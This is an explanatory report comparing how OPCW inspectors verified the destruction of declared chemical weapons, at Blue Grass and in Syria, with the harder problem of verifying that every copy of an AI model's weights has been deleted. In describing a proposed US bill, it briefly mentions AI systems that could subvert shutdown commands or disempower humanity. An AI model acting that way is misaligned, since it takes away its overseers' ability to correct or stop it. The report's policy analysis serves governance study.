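# Verifying the destruction of chemical weapons and the deletion of AI model weights

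## What it means to destroy a chemical weapon or an AI model

The Chemical Weapons Convention, an international treaty in force since 1997, bans chemical weapons and requires its members to destroy any they hold. Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) check the destruction, and in July 2023 the OPCW confirmed the destruction of the last chemical weapon any member had declared. Some American lawmakers now want a federal agency to supervise the destruction of certain AI models as well. But a model is a file that anyone with access can copy in minutes, so it is much less clear what destroying one would mean or how an outsider could confirm it.

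A state that joins the *Chemical Weapons Convention* promises in Article I never to develop, produce, acquire, stockpile, retain, transfer or use chemical weapons. It also promises to destroy the ones it owns, the ones in any place under its jurisdiction or control, and the plants that made them. The treaty's definition of a chemical weapon covers toxic chemicals and the ingredients for making them, munitions built to release them, and equipment designed specifically for use with those munitions. A toxic chemical is not a chemical weapon if its holder intends it for a permitted purpose, such as industry or medicine, and its type and quantity fit that purpose.

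A stockpile is therefore a mix of agent in bulk containers, filled shells, empty shells and specialised equipment. Each state must declare what it has within 30 days of the treaty taking effect for it, and the Convention's *Annex on Implementation and Verification* (the Verification Annex) specifies the detail required. The state gives the name and geographical coordinates of every storage site, with a diagram showing the bunkers. It also gives the total weight of every chemical and, for every kind of munition, the calibre, the number of items and the nominal fill per item. This declared stockpile consists of heavy objects at known locations, but it may not be everything the state has.

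### The treaty's definition of destruction

Paragraph 12 of Part IV(A) of the Verification Annex defines destruction as a process that converts chemicals "in an essentially irreversible way" into a form unsuitable for making chemical weapons, and that makes munitions and other devices permanently unusable. States may choose their own method, but they may not dump the weapons in water, bury them on land or burn them in open pits. Dumping and burial leave the agent chemically unchanged. Open-pit burning does convert it, but is presumably banned because it pollutes and makes it difficult to measure what burned. Each state must also build and run its destruction plants so that inspectors can verify the process, so irreversible destruction without verification would not satisfy the treaty.

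Parts of this apply quite well to a computer file. Overwriting every part of a drive that held the file, or grinding the drive to powder, is as irreversible as anything done to nerve agent. An ordinary delete command is closer to burial, because it typically removes the file's entry from an index and leaves the data in place until something else overwrites it. An engineer can therefore distinguish good methods of erasing a single copy from bad ones.

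Erasing one copy of a model is irreversible only for that copy. A nerve agent's danger is in the material itself, so a state that neutralises a tonne of sarin leaves a tonne less sarin in the world. A model's danger lies in a pattern of numbers, and every copy contains the whole pattern. "The model is destroyed" therefore has to mean that no copy survives on any drive in the world, which cannot be established by erasing one drive, however carefully.

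The treaty's Verification Annex requires a state to destroy at least 1 per cent of its weapons based on the most tightly controlled chemicals within three years, 20 per cent within five, 45 per cent within seven and all of them within ten. Each step is useful on its own, since a state with 55 per cent of its agent left can do less harm than before. But a company that held a hundred copies of a model and erased 45, or even 99, would have achieved roughly nothing, because it could make more copies from any that remained.

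Destroying chemical weapons isn't fully irreversible, because chemists still know how to make more. This is why the treaty separately bans production and requires the destruction of production plants. A developer that erased every copy of a model could likewise train it again from the same code and data, but that would take far more computing power than running a surviving copy. Barnett (2026) points out in *The Closing Window*, a study of how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, that a leading model may need 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs (the specialised chips that do most AI computing) to train and only a cluster of a few GPUs to run. Retraining a model is also slow and hard to hide, while copying it is neither, so a surviving copy is a much more immediate worry than surviving know-how.

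### What model weights are, and how large

The file holds the model's weights, also called parameters, which are the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model behaves. Large current models have hundreds of billions to trillions of them, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues. Nobody can tell what a model will do by reading these numbers, but anyone who has them and suitable hardware can run the model.

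How big is such a file? Take a model with one trillion parameters and store each as an 8-bit number:

$$10^{12} \text{ parameters} \times 8 \text{ bits} = 8 \times 10^{12} \text{ bits} = 1 \text{ terabyte}$$

Developers often store weights more coarsely to save memory, and at 4 bits each the same model takes half a terabyte. A network link that carries 10 gigabits per second, an unremarkable speed inside a data centre, moves the 8-bit version in

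$$\frac{8 \times 10^{12} \text{ bits}}{10^{10} \text{ bits per second}} = 800 \text{ seconds},$$

or a little over 13 minutes, and the 4-bit version in under seven. Real transfers lose some time to overhead, but not enough to matter here. The example is a realistic one, too. Barnett puts the top open models, whose weights anyone may download, at around 1 terabyte. Companies that keep their weights secret mostly keep the size secret as well, but a model ten times larger would still cross the same link in about two and a quarter hours. A memory card the size of a fingernail can hold a terabyte.

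Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a state must declare its past transfers of a chemical weapon only if they exceeded 1 tonne of a chemical in a year, and a plant that can synthesise less than 1 tonne a year does not count as a production facility. Keeping small amounts of agent as weapons is still illegal, but the drafters could set these reporting thresholds because a small amount does limited harm. Model weights have no equivalent threshold, since a single copy provides the entire capability. The Convention also distinguishes permitted chemicals from weapons by whether the holder's quantity fits a peaceful purpose. That test fails for weights because a hospital and an attacker would each need exactly one copy.

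Custody also works differently for chemical weapons and model weights. Once a state has declared its chemical weapons, it may move them only to a destruction plant, and inspectors attach seals during the inventory that would reveal whether anyone had removed stock. An inspector could return to a sealed server room and find the seals intact and the weights still in place without knowing whether someone had copied them over the network, because copying a file, unlike removing a shell, leaves the original where it was.

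### Correctness and completeness

Arms inspectors assess separately whether a declaration is correct, meaning that what the state declared is true, and whether it is complete, meaning that the state declared everything it should have.

Consider a tenant who moves out and hands the landlord three keys with a note reading "three keys". The landlord counts them and tries each one in the door. All three work, so the note is correct. Whether the tenant had a fourth key cut last year is a matter of completeness, and no amount of testing the three keys will settle it. The landlord could ask the neighbours, or the locksmith down the road, but that is a different kind of investigation, with no natural end. (Most landlords skip it and change the lock. The nearest thing to that for a model is to control the machines able to run it.)

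On-site inspection of a declared stockpile is mainly a test of correctness. Under the Verification Annex, inspectors confirm that declarations are accurate by checking the identity and quantity of the chemicals and the type and number of munitions. The negotiators knew that declarations could be incomplete, so Article IV of the Convention requires a state that discovers more chemical weapons after its first declaration to report, secure and destroy those too. This clause helps when a state had lost track of weapons, but it is less useful when the state left them out on purpose.

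Completeness also depends on what has to be listed, and a narrower list is easier to complete but leaves more behind. States may leave out chemical weapons that they buried on their own territory before 1977 and that remain buried, or that they dumped at sea before 1985, so a declaration can be complete under the treaty while old shells still lie on the seabed. An order to delete a model would also have to define what it covers. Backups would surely count, but it is less obvious whether to include compressed versions or derived models, which are made by training the original weights further.

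For chemical weapons, correctness and completeness are fairly separate questions, and inspectors can achieve a lot by verifying correctness alone, because each declared shell they watch a state destroy leaves one fewer. For a model, nearly all the value is in verifying completeness, because confirming that a company has erased every copy on its list is worth little if another copy exists.

### Who might demand that a model be deleted

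A court, a regulator, a lawmaker or a treaty body could demand deletion, and they would not all need the same proof. The party that claims to have deleted the weights is the prover, and the party it has to convince is the verifier. A court can often accept a sworn statement, because it can punish a company that lies. The US Federal Trade Commission, which has ordered companies to delete models they built on improperly obtained data, is in a similar position. A rival government has no such power over the prover and has good reason to distrust it, so it would need stronger proof.

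The broadest recent demand for destruction is in a bill that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, which has not become law. Their short summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, describes a new cabinet-level agency that would "supervise the destruction of artificial superintelligence". It defines that as AI that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. A system also meets the first test if someone could easily modify it to reach that level, so a finished model could qualify without ever having performed at that level. Individuals who break the prohibitions would face up to 20 years in prison. The summary does not specify how to destroy a system or how to judge when its destruction is complete.

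Accounts of the bill differ, so it is harder to say what would happen to existing models. Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, describes a pause on work on systems trained with 10<sup>25</sup> or more computing operations. The pause would last until the new department had staff and clear rules, after which companies would need a charter to build or sell advanced AI. On that account alone, an existing model could stay on its server. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), a critical commentary, describes a harsher provision that would ban developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with any of six "precursor" traits. One of these is the ability to automate AI research, which the sponsors have said today's models can do.

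If Reason has the provision right, the word "possess" means a company could not comply by selling its weights or giving them away, since the new owner would possess them too. It would have to erase the model or remove the trait. The bill would then amount to a deletion order for most leading models, whether or not its sponsors think of it that way. It may never become law. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, thought it unlikely to pass in the Republican-controlled Congress of the time. But Casar has since called a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, a priority for the next Congress, and when an interviewer asked how it would work, he referred to this bill.

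Sanders and Casar want the agency to supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, such as subverting shutdown commands, which may seem gentler than destroying the whole model. This is usually called unlearning, which is further training meant to make a model lose a particular ability or body of knowledge. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates the approach as one to five years from being feasible and describes the techniques of the time as insufficient. Unlearning may also prove intractable for advanced models, and depending on the risk, its effects might have to survive someone training the model further. The more basic problem, which better techniques wouldn't fix, is that unlearning produces a new set of weights and leaves the old set on a drive with the dangerous ability intact. Someone still has to erase every copy of the old set.

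People who draft international agreements on AI have tended to focus on measures other than deletion. Scher and colleagues propose a coalition led by the United States and China that would cap the scale of new training and track chips, while leaving current AI in use. Barnett, who co-wrote that proposal, would not want a treaty to rely on deletion. He argues that once other states know a dangerous model exists, it could be infeasible to show them that all copies had been deleted, "even if they had been". This is a judgement rather than an experimental result, but it follows fairly directly from the sizes involved. It also means that an honest state gains little by complying, since its rivals would have to treat it much like one that had kept a copy. Barnett would prefer that states never train such a model.

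## How inspectors verified the destruction of the American stockpile

Governments that distrusted each other accepted an outside body's finding that a chemical weapons stockpile was gone. The American stockpile was the last declared one to be destroyed. It held 27,769.831 tonnes of weapons in Category 1, the Chemical Weapons Convention's most tightly controlled group, according to the OPCW (2024). The Army kept it at nine sites, one of them on Johnston Atoll in the Pacific. Inspectors checked its destruction under Part IV(A) of the Convention's Verification Annex, *Destruction of Chemical Weapons and Its Verification Pursuant to Article IV*. The procedure is mostly bookkeeping, and much of the effort goes into making sure the records match what is in the bunkers.

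### Declaring and counting the weapons

The accounting starts with the state's declaration, which must give the locations, weights and item counts. It must also identify each chemical by its standard name, structural formula and registry number, and give the proportions of any mixture. For agent in bulk containers, the state adds the purity if it knows it. For empty munitions, it gives the volume each would hold and the chemical it intended to put inside.

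Some of these figures check each other, because the number of munitions times the fill of each should come to roughly the declared weight. Take the M55 rocket, which is almost seven feet long and holds about 10 pounds of nerve agent, according to *Expert panel reviews long debated chemical rocket handling, disposal options*. The Blue Grass Army Depot in Kentucky had 51,740 of them filled with sarin, which gives

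$$51{,}740 \times 10 \text{ lb} \approx 517{,}000 \text{ lb} \approx 259 \text{ US tons},$$

or about half of the 523.4 US tons of agent at the depot. An inspector who found far fewer rockets than that would know something was wrong without doing any chemistry.

Inspectors visit promptly after the declaration to count the weapons. On arrival they receive a figure to check for each type of weapon in each building. They may count everything on the site, everything in the buildings they choose, or every weapon of a type they choose. While they work, they attach seals that reveal any removal. The seals presumably also stop a state that has fewer shells than it declared from moving counted ones into a bunker the inspectors haven't reached. The seals come off after the inventory unless both sides agree to leave them.

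A count doesn't show what is inside the shells. Inspectors therefore pick out individual munitions for sampling and attach a unique tag to each, designed to show any attempt to remove or alter it. Sampling can wait until the destruction schedule makes it practical, but it has to happen before destruction operations end. The obvious way to cheat here would be to drain some shells, refill them with something harmless and keep the agent. If a fraction *f* of the shells are fakes and inspectors sample *n* of them at random, the chance of catching at least one is roughly

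$$P = 1 - (1 - f)^n.$$

If 5 per cent of the shells were fakes and inspectors sampled 60 at random, they would have about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one fake. These numbers are only an illustration, and the OPCW's own sampling plans may be quite different. The size of the stockpile barely affects the result, so a few dozen samples can reveal large-scale fraud among 100,000 shells. A state that had emptied ten shells would very probably escape detection, but it would have gained little agent for the risk.

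After the first count, inspectors aim to ensure that nothing leaves the site undetected. The state may maintain its weapons, but it may not replace the agent or the munition bodies, and the OPCW monitors the maintenance. Instruments can monitor the site between inspections. The OPCW keeps its choice of storage site unpredictable and normally gives the state 48 hours' notice of a visit, or less if there is an urgent problem.

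The U.S. Army's *BGCA treaty office keeps nation in compliance* describes the inspections at Blue Grass. A team of typically five inspectors, all from different countries, put on protective gear and counted the weapons in each bunker, which the Army calls an igloo. They compared the count with the Army's inventory database and checked shipping documents to see how many weapons had gone to the destruction plant. Inspectors visited about once a year, then twice a year once destruction was under way. The 25th inspection, in April 2021, lasted three days. According to the Garrard Central Record's *Chemical Weapons Convention Inspection A Success*, the team accounted for every weapon in storage and reviewed the paperwork for every shipment since the previous October.

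Between visits, staff at the depot and the plant reconciled their records every week, even in weeks when nothing moved. For each type of munition the books had to satisfy a simple equation:

$$\text{declared} = \text{in storage} + \text{in transit or waiting at the plant} + \text{destroyed}$$

If someone had taken a rocket from an igloo and not delivered it to the plant, the right-hand side would have been one rocket short. The shortfall would have remained until somebody noticed it, so an inspection every six or twelve months could be enough.

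### Approving the destruction plant

The destruction plant is the riskiest place in this system because weapons are supposed to disappear there. A state that wanted to keep some agent could try to divert it inside the plant and report it as destroyed. Inspectors therefore need to understand the plant before it starts operating, and the treaty sets a minimum lead time for each step.

| Time before destruction starts | What happens |
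|---|---|
| 270 days | OPCW staff give the state a draft plan for inspecting the plant |
| 240 days | Inspectors make their first visit and judge whether the plan is adequate |
| 180 days | The Executive Council, a governing body made up of member states, finishes reviewing the plan |
| 60 days | Inspectors get access to install and test their equipment and carry out a final engineering review |

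The draft plan draws on a large file of information from the state, including piping and instrumentation drawings, flow rates, temperatures and pressures, the destruction efficiency the plant should achieve, and what comes out of the plant and where it goes. The state also has to describe the inspectors' living quarters, since they may be there for years. The OPCW negotiates a separate agreement for each plant, working from a model agreement.

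The Council's review lets governments settle what will count as adequate evidence while the weapons still exist. Disputes about the method would be much harder to resolve after destruction, when there would be nothing left to examine. At Blue Grass, the OPCW carried out its final engineering review of the first destruction unit in April 2019, according to the OPCW's *Report by the Chairperson of the Executive Council* (2019), and the unit began work that June.

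Once the plant is running, the state must notify the inspection team leader in writing at least four hours before each shipment leaves storage. The notice gives the types and quantities on board, the expected departure and arrival times, the method of transport and whether the load includes tagged munitions. Inspectors confirm that the shipment has arrived and check its contents before anything is destroyed.

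Paragraph 66 then gives them the right to verify seven things, in person and with instruments on site:

- the receipt of weapons at the plant
- the temporary holding area, and the type and quantity of weapons in it
- the type and quantity of weapons being destroyed
- the process of destruction
- the end product
- the mutilation of metal parts
- the integrity of the process and of the plant as a whole

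The last item covers tricks that the other six might not cover, such as a hidden pipe that diverts agent before it reaches the reactor. Inspectors can also enter any part of the plant, tag more munitions in the holding area, watch the analysis of samples and ask for samples of their own. They may also use the plant's routine instrument readings if someone has authenticated the data.

Verifying destruction takes a great deal of labour. During 2023 the OPCW spent 2,572 inspector days at three American destruction facilities and verified the destruction of 358.293 tonnes of Category 1 weapons, or about seven inspector days per tonne. Inspectors were continuously present, used dedicated recording equipment and reviewed the plants' documents.

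### One rocket's route through Blue Grass

Blue Grass held only about 2 per cent of the original American stockpile, but it had several kinds of munitions. The numbers below come from the *Blue Grass Chemical Agent-Destruction Pilot Plant Overview* (2026) by PEO ACWA, the Pentagon office that oversaw the plant. Neutralisation breaks down the agent chemically. VX is another nerve agent, and mustard is a blister agent.

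| Munition | Agent | Number | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| M55 rocket | Sarin | 51,740 | Neutralisation, with some in a detonation chamber |
| M55 rocket | VX | 17,739 | Neutralisation |
| 8-inch projectile | Sarin | 3,977 | Neutralisation |
| 155 mm projectile | VX | 12,816 | Neutralisation |
| 155 mm projectile | Mustard | 15,492 | Detonation chamber |
| **Total** | | **101,764** | |

The last of these munitions was a sarin-filled M55 rocket, destroyed on 7 July 2023. The National Research Council's *Interim Design Assessment for the Blue Grass Chemical Agent Destruction Pilot Plant* (2005) describes in detail the design used for most steps in processing the sarin rockets.

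A forklift takes a pallet of rockets out of the igloo and puts it in a protective container on a trailer. At the plant, workers test the air inside the container for leaking agent before opening it. A conveyor then carries each rocket, still in its firing tube, through an airlock and a blast-resistant door into a room built to contain an explosion. A machine grips the tube so the rocket can't rotate, then drives two punches through the top and three through the bottom. The agent drains to a storage tank. The designers also planned to spray in water at more than 400 pounds per square inch to flush out any solid residue, and then to cut the rocket into nine pieces. They expected the plant to handle an average of about 25 sarin rockets an hour, after allowing for breakdowns and maintenance.

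In practice, the plant departed from this design. Its crews drained the warheads and removed the rocket motors, but then sealed the drained warheads, which still held some agent, in containers and returned them to storage.

That residue made the agent harder to measure. Nerve agent that has spent decades in a rocket can turn partly to gel or crystals, which don't drain. Before the plant opened, the National Academies noted that the amount of gel and crystals in the sarin munitions varied widely between production lots, and that no data existed on how efficiently agent drained without help. Multiplying the number of rockets by 10 pounds would therefore only roughly predict how much liquid would reach the tank. If a rocket yielded 8 pounds, the other 2 might still be in the warhead, or someone might have diverted them, and measuring the tank would not reveal which.

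Inspectors could deal with this by tracking the warheads as well as the drained agent. They had an exact count of the rockets even when the weight of the drained agent was uncertain, and each drained warhead was still recorded as a weapon component until it was destroyed. They therefore didn't need to know precisely how much agent remained in each warhead.

The destruction of the liquid agent was easier to confirm. Operators mixed the nerve agent with a hot caustic solution. The National Academies' *Assessment of Agent Monitoring Strategies* (2012) describes this process as a reaction with water that leaves less toxic products. With sarin, the reaction removes a fluorine atom from the molecule. During the plant's first campaign, which destroyed 8-inch sarin projectiles, operators pumped the resulting liquid, called hydrolysate, to holding tanks only after laboratory analysts had confirmed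 that the agent was destroyed, according to the Garrard Central Record's *Blue Grass Plant Completes First Munitions Destruction Campaign* (2020). Bechtel's *Kentucky plant team eliminates U.S. stockpile of VX nerve agent* describes the same check in a later campaign.

The analysts were looking for very little. The National Research Council gives the required destruction efficiency for this step as 99.9999 per cent, so at most one part in a million could survive. For a rocket with 10 pounds of agent, that is

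$$4.5 \text{ kg} \times 10^{-6} = 4.5 \text{ milligrams}.$$

If the standard had applied to all 475 tonnes of agent at Blue Grass, it would have allowed about 475 grams to remain. But it covered only the chemical reaction, not the agent left in drained warheads. Plant staff presumably ran the tests, which would matter if the state wanted to cheat. The inspectors' right to watch the analysis and request their own samples helps guard against this.

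Inspectors continued verification after the agent had reacted. The designers had intended to treat the hydrolysate on site with water at very high temperature and pressure. The Army instead shipped it to a commercial waste plant in Port Arthur, Texas, where the OPCW verified its destruction. In 2019, American officials presented a plan to hold metal parts at 1,000 degrees Fahrenheit for at least 15 minutes before recycling them. Uncontaminated rocket motors went to a depot in Anniston, Alabama. OPCW records for 2023 also list three rocket motors, with the end caps of their tubes, that the Army destroyed separately at another site in Alabama.

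Some munitions couldn't go through the main plant. X-rays in 2011 had shown that the mustard agent in many projectiles had solidified and would be difficult to drain. The Army destroyed these in a static detonation chamber, an electrically heated vessel in which the heat sets off the explosives and breaks down the agent. The exhaust gases pass through a further heating stage and carbon filters, and the scrap metal is recycled. This process produces no hydrolysate to test, so inspectors presumably relied more on the count of munitions going in, the chamber's operating records and the scrap coming out.

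Inspectors returned to the Blue Grass igloos on 9 August 2023 and confirmed that no chemical munitions remained in storage, the Garrard Central Record reported. The drained warheads still had to be destroyed, and the last one went into a detonation chamber on 11 September 2025, more than two years after the official end of destruction. Inspectors made four quarterly visits during 2024 to verify the disposal of this waste (OPCW, 2025). These visits were much less intensive than a continuous presence, and total inspector days at destruction facilities fell from 2,572 in 2023 to 163 in 2024.

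The July 2023 announcement is a reasonable date for the end of the munitions, because a punctured, drained warhead is useless as a weapon. But some of the nerve agent still remained, and the treaty's definition of destruction covers the chemical as well as the munition. PEO ACWA treats the warheads as contaminated waste, but also as weapon components that inspectors had to track to destruction.

### Totals and cost

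On 7 July 2023, the OPCW (2023) announced that it had verified the destruction of 72,304.34 tonnes of declared stockpiles. This included 70,493.640 tonnes in Category 1 and 1,810.703 tonnes in Category 2, which covers weapons based on chemicals outside Category 1. States had also destroyed 417,833 items in Category 3, which covers empty munitions and specialised equipment. Eight states had declared these weapons. They included Syria, whose declaration turned out to be incomplete, and one state that has asked the OPCW not to name it.

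The total depends on accounting choices. The Category 1 figure includes 2.913 tonnes that states withdrew for permitted purposes instead of destroying. The 72,304.34 tonnes exclude a thickening agent that Russia declared and remnants of weapons in Iraq. These cases do not affect the overall picture, but a verifier needs rules for them to account for 100 per cent of what was declared.

The American stockpile made up about 39 per cent of the Category 1 total. According to the U.S. Department of Defense's *US Completes Chemical Weapons Stockpile Destruction Operations*, destruction began on Johnston Atoll in 1990, seven years before the treaty took effect. The OPCW did not yet exist, so its inspectors could not have observed that early work.

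American officials told the visiting Executive Council delegation in 2019 that they expected the whole programme to cost around $36 billion. Seven of the nine sites had already cost $24 billion, and the officials expected Blue Grass to cost about $6.5 billion in total and the depot at Pueblo, Colorado, about $5 billion. The estimate covered operating and dismantling the plants, but not storing the weapons or preparing nearby communities for an accident.

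On those figures, the programme cost about $1.3 million per tonne of declared agent, and Blue Grass cost nearly $14 million per tonne. Little of this can have been spent on verification itself. Most of it presumably went on building and running plants that could safely take apart old explosives full of nerve agent. The state needed to do this anyway, and inspectors only had to observe the process.

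### The missed deadline

The ten-year deadline for destroying Category 1 weapons was 29 April 2007, and the treaty allowed extensions to no later than 29 April 2012. The United States received an extension to that final date and missed it. According to the OPCW, it had destroyed 90 per cent of its Category 1 weapons by the end of 2011, while Russia had destroyed 60 per cent and Libya 54 per cent. The American programme finished 11 years and about ten weeks after the extended deadline.

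Much of the delay came from a domestic argument over how to destroy the weapons. Congress had required the Pentagon to look for alternatives to incineration, and the Pentagon chose neutralisation for Pueblo in 2002 and for Blue Grass in 2003. Construction at Blue Grass began in 2006, but the plant did not destroy its first munition until 2019. Members of the 2019 delegation heard that state environmental rules and the recommendations of local citizens had strongly influenced the technology and the schedule.

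By 2011, Russia and the United States had acknowledged that they would miss the final deadline of April 2012, and Libya had recently done the same, Arms Control Today reported. The treaty's members could not lawfully extend the deadline and did not want to amend the treaty. In OPCW's *Final Extended Deadline of 29 April 2012* (2011), they decided that any state that missed the date would have to finish "in the shortest time possible" under the same verification as before. Each late state had to submit a detailed plan with a completion date and report on its progress at every regular session of the Executive Council. The head of the OPCW would report separately, using information from the organisation's own inspectors. The members would review progress every year, and delegations would visit the late states.

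These measures imposed no penalty. The decision also recorded that the delay had nothing to do with the three states' commitment to the treaty, although the delay meant missing a legal deadline. During the 2019 visit, the head of the OPCW acknowledged that he had received complaints about how long the Americans were taking.

Still, it was a sensible way to handle the problem, because the other members could see what remained and didn't have to take the United States' word for it. At Pueblo, all 102 igloos were open to inspection, and inspectors had visited 24 times between 1997 and September 2018. The plant had raised its pace from about 125 munitions a day to around 300. The United States finished late, but it beat the date it eventually committed to, 30 September 2023, by 12 weeks.

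### The physical facts behind the procedure

This procedure depended on the weapons having mass and taking up space. To divert even 1 per cent of the Blue Grass munitions, someone would have had to remove about 1,000 rockets and shells from guarded bunkers and store them elsewhere. Inspectors could use fairly simple methods to count what was left.

Chemical weapons are also dangerous to move. By May 2005, Blue Grass had recorded 91 leaking sarin rockets, which workers had enclosed in protective packaging. Moving munitions safely took trained people, protective containers and air monitoring. Anyone moving them in secret would have needed similar precautions or faced a serious risk of poisoning. Copying a file carries no comparable danger, so it needs no specialised transport that an inspector might notice.

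A chemical weapon cannot be copied. Replacing a destroyed rocket would require more agent and another munition, which would require some kind of production plant. The treaty's members had declared 97 such plants, and by the end of 2023 the OPCW had certified 74 as destroyed and 23 as converted to permitted uses. The number of declared rockets therefore stayed fixed during an American destruction campaign, while inspectors tracked them from storage to the destruction plant. Inspectors could not detect a copied file of model weights from similar records, because every entry would still be correct.

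Finally, sarin that has reacted with caustic in a tank in Kentucky cannot also be in a rocket somewhere else, so inspectors who tested the hydrolysate had evidence that the stockpile itself had shrunk. Model weights can be copied, so an inspector who confirmed that one drive had been overwritten would still not know whether the weights remained on another.

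## Why verified destruction missed undeclared weapons

The OPCW's announcement of July 2023 covered only weapons "from the stockpiles declared by all States Parties" (the treaty's members). It did not cover any weapons held by Egypt or North Korea, which have never joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, or any that a member hid or made after its declaration. By then the OPCW had reported monthly on Syria, one of the eight states counted in the announcement, for nearly ten years, but had never been able to confirm that Syria's declaration was complete.

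### Syria's declaration

Syria joined the Convention on 14 September 2013, about three weeks after a sarin attack on Ghouta, outside Damascus. The attack killed an estimated 1,400 people, according to *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria* (Flatoff, 2026). Bashar al-Assad's government declared 26 locations connected with chemical weapons, 27 production facilities and a stock of chemicals. Ships took the chemicals out of the country in 2014, and other states destroyed them. Inspectors also verified the destruction of all 27 production facilities. This dealt with nearly everything Syria had declared, which was a considerable achievement during a civil war.

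The problem was Syria's list of its chemical weapons. From 2014, an OPCW team compared the list with other evidence and recorded 26 "outstanding issues" that Syria had to explain. *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026), the OPCW's 152nd monthly report on the subject, states that inspectors had spent 12 years uncovering "gaps, discrepancies, and inconsistencies" and had resolved 7 of the 26 issues. The other 19 involved potentially large quantities of agent and munitions that Syria had not declared or that inspectors had not verified.

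More direct evidence came in 2017 when, as Flatoff recounts, the government used sarin against civilians in Khan Shaykhun, three years after the declared chemicals had left the country. Syria must have kept some sarin or its ingredients, or made more. In July 2020 the OPCW's Executive Council gave Syria 90 days to declare the facilities behind three attacks in March 2017, declare all the chemical weapons it still had and resolve the outstanding issues. It did none of this, and in April 2021 the treaty's members suspended several of Syria's rights.

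So inspectors had good reason to think the declaration was incomplete long before they could show anyone a hidden weapon. They didn't know where to look, or couldn't get access. Under the Convention, any member can request a "challenge inspection" of any site in another member state, which has to accept it. But no member had ever requested one by the time Assad fell. A request has to name a place, and inspectors in wartime Syria would have depended for their safety on the government they were investigating.

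### What inspectors found after Assad

Rebels overthrew Assad in December 2024, and the new authorities agreed to help the OPCW. Its teams began visiting suspected sites in March 2025. They had plenty to visit, because the OPCW had information suggesting that more than 100 locations beyond the original 26 might have played a part in the programme. If all of them did, Assad's government had declared only about a fifth of the relevant sites:

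$$\frac{26}{26 + 100} \approx 21\%$$

By late May 2026, after about 14 months, the teams had visited more than 20 locations. At that pace, visiting 100 sites once each would take nearly six years. The security situation caused some of the delay, forcing OPCW staff to leave Syria on 17 March 2026 and suspend their work there for several weeks.

The search was also expensive. Governments had given or pledged €64.3 million for the OPCW's missions in Syria, which include investigations of past attacks. An earlier fund for destroying the declared weapons had received more than €48 million, not counting what some states spent on destruction themselves.

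In May 2026, a team went to several undeclared sites in central Syria and near the northern coast. Within about three weeks it found dozens of undeclared aerial bombs and rockets, along with chemicals, equipment and thousands of pages of documents. The OPCW was still analysing the chemicals when it reported the find. In an article for a Syrian human rights group, *How Did Assad Deceive the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons?*, Abdulghany puts the number of munitions at more than 70 and lists sarin ingredients and mixing equipment among the other finds. He calls the 2013 declaration a deliberate fraud.

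Finding 42 of Syria's aerial bombs took 12 years, but once Syria declared them, the ordinary procedure led to their destruction in about three months. In June Syria amended its declaration to add a production facility, a chemical used to make nerve agents, empty munitions and two storage sites. In July the Executive Council approved the arrangements for inspecting the storage sites and verifying the destruction of the munitions. In August inspectors confirmed that the stocks they checked matched the new declaration and watched Syria destroy the 42 bombs.

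The bombs were empty, which put them in Category 3, according to The Algemeiner's *Syria Begins Destroying Assad-Era Chemical Weapons* (2026). Destroying them therefore did not settle the more important question of how much agent Assad's government had kept. All 19 outstanding issues were still open in September.

The OPCW's head, Sabrina Dallafior, said in a speech on 24 November that a search team had earlier that month found what it believed to be equipment for producing or using chemical weapons, according to Ibrahim (2026), *OPCW commends Syria's cooperation in destroying chemical weapons from ousted regime*, a report for Syria's state news agency. The day before, a Syrian minister had announced the destruction of a first "chemical missile" under OPCW verification, according to Shatta (2026), *La Syrie démantèle l’héritage des armes chimiques*, from the same agency. Ibrahim's account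 of the speech mentions only the 42 bombs, so the minister may have been using "missile" loosely.

### Why the search succeeded in 2026

The OPCW's legal powers over Syria were much the same before and after the change of government in December 2024. Syria had owed inspectors a complete declaration since 2013. The big difference was that the people who controlled the sites now wanted inspectors to find what had not been declared. The end of most of the fighting must have helped too, and it is hard to separate the two effects.

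Cooperation gave inspectors several kinds of evidence to check against each other. They could enter sites and take samples, and they repeatedly interviewed experts from the old programme. Syrian authorities handed over 34 sealed boxes of documents in January 2026 and three more, containing over 7,500 pages, in March. In June, Syria's ambassador told the Security Council that his government had arranged 32 visits and supplied more than 60,000 pages, according to the United Nations' *‘Momentous Discovery’ Marks ‘Major Leap Forward’ in Accountability for Syria’s Chemical Weapons*.

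A new government also loses little by revealing what its predecessor hid. Syria's current leaders can blame Assad for every hidden bomb, and they regained the country's treaty rights in July 2026 partly because they had helped to find some. A government or company that revealed something it had hidden itself would be admitting its own wrongdoing, so discovery would probably be harder in most other cases than it was in Syria.

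Even with this help, 75 undeclared cylinders disappeared from a location in the Aleppo area, where inspectors visited sites in January 2026. Syria had reported the location to the OPCW. The Syrian army opened an investigation, which had not finished by May. Flatoff reports that Mohamad Katoub, Syria's ambassador to the OPCW, told an interviewer he doesn't believe a "100-percent accurate declaration" will be possible. His doubt is worth taking seriously because he has more reason than most people to say the opposite.

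### Russia's objection

Russia, which had been Assad's ally, disputed the meaning of the finds. At the Security Council in June, its delegate accused the OPCW of rushing to assign blame without an adequate investigation and said it had compromised itself long ago. In a September meeting transcribed in the United Nations' *The situation in the Middle East* (2026), he pointed out that armed groups had controlled large parts of Syria during the war and that Islamic State fighters had used chemical agents, so he saw reasonable doubt about whether the weapons had belonged to the former government.

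He was right that finding a bomb at a site does not establish who put it there, and Syria's new leaders have an obvious interest in blaming the old ones. But the explanation fits these finds poorly. An aerial bomb is of little use without an aircraft, and the insurgents had virtually no air force. They might have captured the bombs from an army depot, but then the army would have had chemical bombs that it should have declared. Russia's argument could matter a great deal in a criminal trial, where prosecutors have to show who was responsible, but it is much weaker as a defense of the 2013 declaration.

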